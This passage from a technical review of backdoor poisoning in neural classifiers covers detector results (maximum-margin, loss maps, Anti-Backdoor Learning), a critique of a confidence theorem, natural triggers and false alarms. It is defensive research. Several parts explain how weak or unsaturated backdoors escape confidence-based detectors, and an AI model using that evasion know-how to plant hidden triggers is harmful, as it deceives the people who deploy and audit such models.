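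Dirty-label patches show a similar decline when the attack is weak. In *Confidence Matters*, Wang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate of a patch attack on CIFAR-10 and ran their detector at each rate. For each class, the detector takes the 50 training images with the highest confidence and searches for a small patch that changes their predictions. It then applies the same patch to the 50 images with the lowest confidence. In the target class, most of the high-confidence images should contain the trigger. A patch that destroys the trigger changes the predictions for those images but has little effect on the low-confidence ones. This contrast gives a high anomaly score, and a score above 3.5 counts as a detection.

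| Share of the whole training set | Poisoned images | ASR | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,500 | 96.3% | 199.7 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 77.7% | 32.0 |
| 0.08% | 40 | 73.6% | 6.2 |
| 0.07% | 35 | 72.3% | 4.2 |
| 0.06% | 30 | 66.4% | 0 |
| 0.05% | 25 | 57.4% | 0 |

The signal disappeared when the attack success rate (ASR) fell below about 70%, even though every poisoned image had been relabelled. The score is only an indirect measure of confidence, and it fluctuated without a clear trend at poisoning rates above 3%. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports that, for another detector, lowering the ASR of a warping attack makes the target class stand out less.

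The type of label still affects how many images an attacker needs. In these two studies, 50 relabelled images gave an ASR of 78%, while 75 correctly labelled ones gave 65%. The comparison is rough because the networks and patches differed, but it is consistent with the weaker pressure on a network to learn clean-label triggers during training.

Triggers with similar attack success rates (ASRs) can still differ in how often they are detected. On traffic signs, the faint chessboard had an ASR of 99.8% and the single bright pixel 99.2%, but Wang and colleagues detected the chessboard in 22 of 30 networks and the pixel in all 30. On CIFAR-100, they detected the chessboard in six of ten networks and each of the other four triggers in all ten. The chessboard also resisted clipping, so a trigger that spreads its effect thinly may produce a less conspicuous margin at the same success rate.

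The strength of a given type of attack can also vary with the network. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the warping attack had an ASR of 96.9% on a PreAct-ResNet18, 80.5% on a VGG16 and 34.1% on a MobileNetV2, while the blended attack's ASR stayed between 96.9% and 99.8% on all three. On MobileNetV2, average confidence in the target class would be far lower for warping than for blending, mostly because warping failed on about two images in three. A fair comparison would match the attacks by ASR, or report confidence separately for the triggered images on which the attack succeeded.

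### Why warping depends on the exact warp

WaNet differs from the other families because its noise mode adds inexact warps with true labels to the training data. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which studies backdoors in adapted versions of the image-and-text model CLIP, gives the probabilities as 0.7 for a clean image, 0.1 for the exact warp and 0.2 for an inexact one.

Among the warped trucks, one third have the exact warp and the label "bird", and two thirds have an inexact warp and the label "truck". If a network could detect only that a truck was warped, it would minimize its loss by giving "bird" a probability of one third. It would still predict "truck", and the attack would fail. A probability near one for "bird" is optimal only if the network can tell the exact warp from the inexact ones.

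The labels therefore force the logits to change steeply. Suppose the "bird" logit must exceed the "truck" logit by 5 on a truck image with the exact warp, and the "truck" logit must exceed the "bird" logit by 5 on the same image with a slightly different warp. The difference between the two logits must then change by 10 when pixels move only slightly. An ordinary patch attack includes no slightly altered patches with true labels, so its training data doesn't require such a steep change.

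Noise mode limits which inputs activate the backdoor, but apparently doesn't weaken the response to correctly warped ones. Peng and colleagues found an average confidence close to 100% for warps, although their summary figure does not isolate the effect of noise mode. In the maximum-margin study, the target class stood out in all ten WaNet networks. The search used in that study does not need to reproduce the warp, since any legal input with a large margin is enough.

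The input-aware attack has a related rule, which penalises the classifier during training if one image's trigger also works on another image. The target class stood out in most of these networks too.

### Training loss in 2025

Xu and colleagues plotted how the attack families differ during training. They scored each CIFAR-10 training image with two networks, using the cross-entropy loss for its training label as the score. One is the suspicious network after five epochs. The other is CLIP, which can classify images without training on the dataset, so it has not learned the backdoor. The plot shows the percentile rank of each score. Xu and colleagues call it an "entropy map", but the scores do not measure how the probability is spread over all classes.

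They poisoned 5% of the training set for most attacks. For clean-label attacks they used 50%, which must again refer to the target class and amounts to the same 2,500 images. The maps show several patterns:

- **Patches and blended images** form tight clusters. CLIP's loss is high because the label contradicts the object, and the suspicious network's loss is low because the trigger predicts the label.
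- **Input-aware triggers** and BPP, which coarsens the image's colours, are more spread out. The extra noise images cover a wide range on both axes.
- **Clean-label images** look ordinary to CLIP, since their labels are correct, but tend to have a low loss in the suspicious network.

ISSBA hides a different pattern in each image, and Xu and colleagues group it with the dynamic attacks. However, its map resembles that of a patch attack, and it adds no noise images to the training set. The spread therefore seems to come from the noise images rather than the variety of the triggers.

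The same study provides indirect evidence on warping attacks. Xu and colleagues applied the defence from *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which isolates the images with the lowest loss early in training and then makes the network unlearn them.

| Attack | Noise images in training | ASR without defence | ASR after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | No | 93.8% | 1.1% |
| Blended image | No | 99.8% | 4.4% |
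| ISSBA | No | 97.3% | 3.9% |
| Sine wave (clean-label) | No | 93.9% | 0.4% |
| Turner's attack (clean-label) | No | 98.4% | 5.2% |
| Warping (WaNet) | Yes | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| Input-aware | Yes | 94.9% | 83.0% |

The defence worked on every attack in the table except the two that used noise images. This is probably because a network takes longer to fit a trigger when similar distortions appear with true labels, so the poisoned images no longer have the lowest loss. The unlearning step could also have caused the failures, but the table does not separate its effect from that of image selection.

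FLIP, which changes some training labels but no images, is the clearest exception to the usual pattern. Its attack success rate was 99.2%, but the relabelled images tended to have a high loss in the suspicious network. An effective backdoor can therefore coexist with low confidence on the poisoned training examples, at least after five epochs. These examples contain no trigger, so their loss does not measure the network's confidence when the trigger appears.

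Percentile ranks also don't show how large the differences are. An image with a confidence of 0.9999 has one hundredth the loss of an image with a confidence of 0.99, and the two may be far apart on the map even though both predictions are almost saturated. After only five epochs, the maps measure learning speed more than final confidence.

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, found another difference between clean and poisoned training images with the same label. For each image, they calculated the direction of small change in a layer's activations that would most increase the logit of its label. In CIFAR-10 networks with a blended or ISSBA backdoor, these directions varied much more within the target class than within the other classes, and the clean and poisoned images formed separate groups. The label's logit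 therefore depends on different activations in the two groups. The angle between the directions does not show which group has the higher logit, so the result does not fill the gap in confidence measurements for blended triggers.

### The families side by side

The table combines these results with the earlier evidence on learning speed, activations and stability. The margin row gives detection counts on CIFAR-10, which show how often the target class stood out but not by how much. "No figure" means that none of the cited studies measured that quantity for that attack family.

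| Quantity | Patch, dirty-label | Blended, dirty-label | Warping (WaNet) | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on triggered test images | Average close to 1 | Above 0.85 for each counted success; no average | Average close to 1 | No figure |
| Final confidence on poisoned training images | 0.95, against 0.92 for clean images, at 85% ASR | No figure | No figure | Higher than clean for most images when ASR exceeds 95% |
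| Maximum margin stands out | 27 of 30 with one source class, 30 of 30 with nine (BadNets) | 26 and 30 of 30 for a small patch; no figure for whole images | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 at 11% ASR, rising to 10 of 10 at 94% |
| Learning speed | Usually early; augmentation can hide it | Early | Indirect evidence that noise images delay it | Early at high poisoning rates, less reliable at lower ones |
| Activation growth | Large; clipping removes most of the backdoor | Same for a small patch; no figure for whole images | Clipping removes most of the backdoor | Clipping removes most of the backdoor |
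| Stability when the image or network changes | High in all three tests | High only when the network's parameters grow | High when parameters grow; mixed when pixels are multiplied | Usually high when parameters grow; otherwise depends on the attack |

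## Whether a backdoor needs high confidence, and what else produces it

Many backdoored classifiers are highly confident, but this does not establish that a backdoor needs unusual confidence to work, or that unusual confidence in one class reveals a backdoor. Neither claim implies the other. If a backdoor can work without unusual confidence, an attacker may be able to evade detectors that rely on it, and if clean classifiers can also be unusually confident in one class, those detectors will flag them too.

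### A theorem about the loss on clean data

The main theoretical support for the first claim comes from *Confidence Matters*, in which Wang and colleagues argue that an effective attack usually needs high confidence on the poisoned training images. Let R(g) be the average cross-entropy loss of a classifier g on clean data, and let g* be the classifier that minimises it. The attacker relabels a share a_z of each class z as the target class t, so training minimises a different quantity:

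R_a(g) = Σ_z Pr(y = z) × { a_z E[ℓ(g(x), t)] + (1 − a_z) E[ℓ(g(x), z)] }

Here ℓ(g(x), t) is the loss on image x if its label is t, and E averages over the images of class z. Call the classifier that minimises this g_a. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(g_a) − R(g*) ≤ 4C + 2M √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ) + 2 Σ_z a_z Σ_i | ℓ(g*(xᵢ), z) − ℓ(g_a(xᵢ), t) |

For each poisoned image xᵢ from class z, the last sum compares the clean classifier's loss on the source label with the poisoned classifier's loss on the target label. The other terms depend on the number of training images n, the largest possible loss M, and the Rademacher complexity C, which measures how well the available classifiers can fit random labels.

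Wang and colleagues take a large difference on the left as a sign that the ASR may be high. If the two losses are close for each poisoned image and the attacker poisons few images, the last term is small, and they infer that a highly effective attack is less likely.

But the left side measures performance on clean images with their true labels, and a good backdoor leaves that performance almost unchanged. Of the three CIFAR-10 attacks in the 2024 version of the study by Wang and colleagues, the one with the highest ASR, 99.95%, lowered clean accuracy the least, by 0.4 percentage points. The other two had an ASR of about 96% and lowered it by 0.8 and 1.8 points. These figures measure accuracy rather than loss, but they give no reason to expect the loss on clean images to rise with the ASR.

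The bound is also likely to be very loose. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so M exists only if something else limits the loss, and C is large for networks that can memorise arbitrary labels.

### Leaving out the trigger

The formula for R_a contains the image x but no trigger. Wang and colleagues assume that the trigger changes the image so little that they can approximately ignore it. Under this assumption, an image of a truck with the square and the same image without it are the same input, so a classifier has to give both the same output.

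This removes the only feature the classifier could use to determine when to predict "bird". If the attacker relabels 1% of the trucks, then by the label-frequency argument the optimal probability of "bird" is 0.01 for every truck. The ASR then could not exceed the rate at which the classifier mistakes ordinary trucks for birds. The proof also assumes that poisoning does not change the predictions on clean data. Together, the two assumptions rule out the successful attack that the theorem is meant to describe.

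A trigger that barely changes an image's pixel values can still have a large effect on the network. The chessboard pattern, for example, is almost invisible but nearly always works.

The conclusion still does not follow when the trigger is put back into the formula. A flexible network can then fit the clean trucks as "truck" and the triggered ones as "bird". Its loss on clean data can equal the clean classifier's whether the ASR is 5% or 100%, so the left side of the theorem no longer contains information about the attack.

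Even if the link to ASR held, the theorem would not require high confidence. Its last term depends on the absolute difference between two losses, so it also grows when the poisoned classifier is less confident. Suppose the clean classifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.95 on an image, a loss of 0.051.

| Probability of "bird" after poisoning | Loss after poisoning | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
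| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.460 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.051 |

The unconfident prediction contributes nine times as much to the bound as the saturated one. Because a loss cannot fall below zero, extra confidence can contribute at most 0.051 for this image.

The better evidence for the claim therefore comes from *Confidence Matters*, which found that the confidence gap between poisoned and clean training images widened as the attack became more successful. This is a correlation under ordinary training, so it doesn't establish whether an attack could succeed without the extra confidence.

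### A positive margin is enough

A classifier chooses the class with the largest logit, so an attack succeeds if the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by any margin. With ten classes and nine equal losing logits, a margin of 0.1 gives a confidence of only 0.11. If every triggered image had that margin, the attack success rate would still be 100%.

Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by ten can turn a saturated backdoor into an unsaturated one. This divides every logit by ten and leaves every prediction the same. A margin of 10 becomes a margin of 1, and the confidence falls from 0.9996 to 0.23, while the ASR and the clean accuracy do not change. A backdoor therefore does not need high absolute confidence.

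This rescaling also lowers confidence on clean images, so the model could still be more confident on triggered images than on clean ones. Testing whether a backdoor needs that difference takes separate evidence. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues found that models trained to have unremarkable maximum margins can keep a high attack success rate, so a backdoor doesn't need an unusually large maximum margin either.

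There is still a practical reason for ASR and margin to rise together. The margin varies between images, and an attack that works on nearly all of them needs an average margin that is large compared with this variation. If the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an average of 1.6 gives an ASR of 95%, and an average of 2.3 gives 99%. With a standard deviation of 3, the same rates need averages of 4.9 and 7.0. A margin of 7.0 usually means saturation, but a margin of 2.3 corresponds to a confidence of only 0.53 when the nine losing logits are equal. An attack can therefore reach a high ASR without saturation if the trigger has a similar effect on every image.

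Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so ordinary training keeps increasing the margin beyond what an attack needs. Saturation is best understood as a usual result of this training rather than a requirement for a backdoor to work.

Measures of confidence can also give different results for the same attack. The label-smoothed attack by Peng and colleagues gave the target class an average probability of only about 50% when one of its triggers was present. Wang and colleagues trained one network with this kind of attack at each of three poisoning rates, and the target class had an abnormal maximum margin in all three. A likely reason is that the search for the maximum margin can combine features of several triggers in one input, while an ordinary test image might contain only one trigger. Three networks are too few to establish how reliable this result is.

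### Backdoors under differential privacy

Another test is to train with differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing any one training example only slightly changes the distribution of possible trained models. This should make it harder for a network to fit individual examples closely.

Wang and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 networks this way, capping each image's gradient at a length of 2.0 and setting the scale of the added noise to 0.1. The attacks used a BadNets patch, with all nine other classes as source classes. The maximum margins of all classes shrank, but the target class still stood out.

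The method damaged the ordinary task more than the backdoor. For the same kind of attack, clean accuracy fell from 91.6% under ordinary training to 58.1%, while ASR fell from 99.9% to 87.6%. One likely reason is that the guarantee limits the influence of single examples, but the trigger appears in hundreds of them. Even when the gradient of each poisoned image is capped, the images can still push the network in the same direction.

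The low clean accuracy also makes it easier for a backdoor to work with a small margin, because a network that barely recognises trucks gives the trigger less evidence to outweigh. Stronger privacy may still weaken the backdoor, since Wang and colleagues report that more noise severely reduced the ASR.

### Clean classifiers that look backdoored

The second claim fails first because some clean classifiers have an outlying class by chance. Wang and colleagues pool all their CIFAR-10 networks and report how the results depend on their test's p-value threshold for declaring a backdoor.

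| Threshold | Clean networks flagged | Backdoored networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common backdoors are. At the 0.05 threshold, about 89% of alarms would be correct if half of all networks had a backdoor, but only about 8% would be if one network in 100 had one. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it misses more backdoors and does not protect against false alarms from clean networks that have a large margin for some systematic reason.

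Unequal class sizes can also make a backdoor test flag a clean network. Wang and colleagues trained clean networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from each of nine classes and a larger number of trucks. Their test still worked with a moderate excess of trucks but raised false alarms when the imbalance became severe. Imbalance may also explain why the test wrongly flagged 10% of clean traffic-sign networks, even though it should have been more reliable there than on CIFAR-10 because it had 43 classes to compare.

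Class size could also distort the backdoor experiments, because a dirty-label attack enlarges the target class. To check, Wang and colleagues built a poisoned training set with 4,000 images in every class. The test for an abnormal margin gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, below the threshold of 0.05. Poisoning can therefore produce an abnormal margin without class imbalance, although this control used only one attack.

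They also produced a large margin on purpose, without a backdoor. They trained a clean network to minimise

average cross-entropy − β × (maximum margin of "truck")

with β set to 0.00001. The network classified 91.42% of test images correctly, about the same as an ordinary one, but the test returned a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. This clean network looked more suspicious than the backdoored one with balanced classes. An honest developer has little reason to train a network this way, as Wang and colleagues point out, but the result proves that neither a trigger nor poisoned data is necessary for an extreme maximum margin.

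### Overfitting without an attacker

In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, Wang and colleagues list class imbalance, too little variety in the training data and training for too long as ordinary causes of overfitting. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on a set in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. When they extended training from 200 to 1,000 epochs, accuracy rose on the common classes but fell on the two rarest.

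They then capped the network's activations, choosing the caps to fit a small balanced set of images and to reduce the maximum margins. After 200 epochs of training, this raised overall accuracy from 73.4% to 81.0%. Most of the improvement came from fitting the caps to balanced data. In a further test, the caps gave 80.1% with no penalty on the margins, compared with 80.8% at the best setting. This weakens the evidence that large margins contribute to the bias towards common classes.

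In the same study, caps chosen to preserve the logits of clean images worked well against many backdoors but did not help with overfitting from class imbalance, where accuracy slipped from 73.4% to 72.6%. The logits of clean images are themselves biased in an imbalanced network but mostly sound in a backdoored one, where the problem appears when the trigger is present. A large margin together with poor accuracy on rare classes is therefore a reason to suspect class imbalance before an attack.

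High confidence can also mislead about single images. Wang and colleagues ran STRIP, the test that overlays other pictures, on the clean CIFAR-10 training set, and it flagged 163 images as poisoned. After they poisoned 250 images, or 0.5% of the set, it flagged 225, of which 65 were clean. An inspector who saw only the number of flagged images would have had trouble telling the two training sets apart.

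### Triggers that nobody planted

Some clean networks respond to a small pattern much as a backdoored network responds to its trigger. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call these natural backdoors. They start with a finished network and search for a change g to the image that minimises

average of [ ℓ(f(g(x)), t) + λ × penalty on the size of the change ]

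where f is the network and t the class they want it to predict. The penalty grows steeply as the change approaches a set limit, which keeps the pattern small or faint.

In VGG16, a standard ImageNet network, they found a patch that covers 0.9% of the image and moves 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images into one class. The planted patch they use for comparison covers 4.6%. They found 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models, with at least one in every model. The effect also occurs in text, where adding the word "tomatoes" changed a film-review classifier's verdict on about 90% of test reviews.

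These figures are success rates, not confidences. The search minimises cross-entropy, so it tends to find patterns that make the network confident, but any positive margin counts as a success. Finding an effective pattern is therefore poor evidence of tampering. But such a pattern need not cause a false alarm in a test that compares classes, because several classes may have natural triggers of similar strength.

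Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data and partly to the network's design and training. This fits the uniformity explanation. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) recovered a characteristic pattern for each class from networks trained on natural data and found that these patterns could serve directly as triggers.

Some backdoors called natural are planted rather than arising in clean training. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) looks for everyday objects that already appear beside the main subject in collections such as ImageNet. These objects become triggers only after someone relabels the pictures, as in an ordinary backdoor attack.

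### Do natural triggers cause false alarms?

The most extensive test of this question comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA in which several teams built backdoor detectors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), identified clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. These made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds. The detectors used various methods, so the errors do not all concern confidence or margins.

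Shared errors suggest that something in the misjudged models resembles a backdoor. These models had often undergone stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs. In one round on text classification, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings were judged correctly.

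Reese and colleagues also searched for natural triggers in traffic-sign models by optimising patches of several sizes on both clean and backdoored models. Small patches on the sign sometimes worked unusually well on the backdoored models, but mostly because the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. Once they removed patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, success rates were similar for clean and backdoored models.

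In that round, however, at least half of the teams misjudged only one of 108 clean models. Clean models can evidently be about as vulnerable to optimised patches as backdoored ones without most detectors flagging them. The link between natural triggers and false alarms is plausible but unproven.

### Weaker results on point clouds

Natural triggers may matter more for some kinds of data than for others. A point cloud represents an object as a set of points in three-dimensional space, such as those a laser scanner records. In *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) inserted a small cluster of points as the trigger. The cluster could imitate a real object, such as a ball that a pedestrian carries. Their attack succeeded at least 87% of the time.

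Wang and colleagues tried their maximum-margin test on this attack and on a backdoor in a spoken-command classifier, using ten clean and ten backdoored networks for each.

| Data | ASR | Clean networks judged correctly | Backdoored networks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 99.4% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Point clouds | 99.0% | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The two attacks were almost equally successful, so a weak backdoor cannot explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause may be "intrinsic" backdoors, which also exist in clean point-cloud classifiers.

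This could account for both kinds of error. Suppose most classes have a maximum margin near 20, while one naturally uniform class reaches 38. In a clean network, that class stands out and causes a false alarm. In a backdoored network whose target class reaches 40, it makes the target look less exceptional, so the test may miss the backdoor. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the misjudged networks had such a class. Each group also had only ten networks, so a detection rate of seven in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

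A detector designed for this kind of trigger may do better. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) presents one that tries to reconstruct the trigger. Like the maximum-margin test, it needs neither the training set nor clean classifiers for comparison. But reconstruction also has to deal with intrinsic backdoors, and *MM-BD* (Wang and colleagues) describes ruling them out in general as an open problem.
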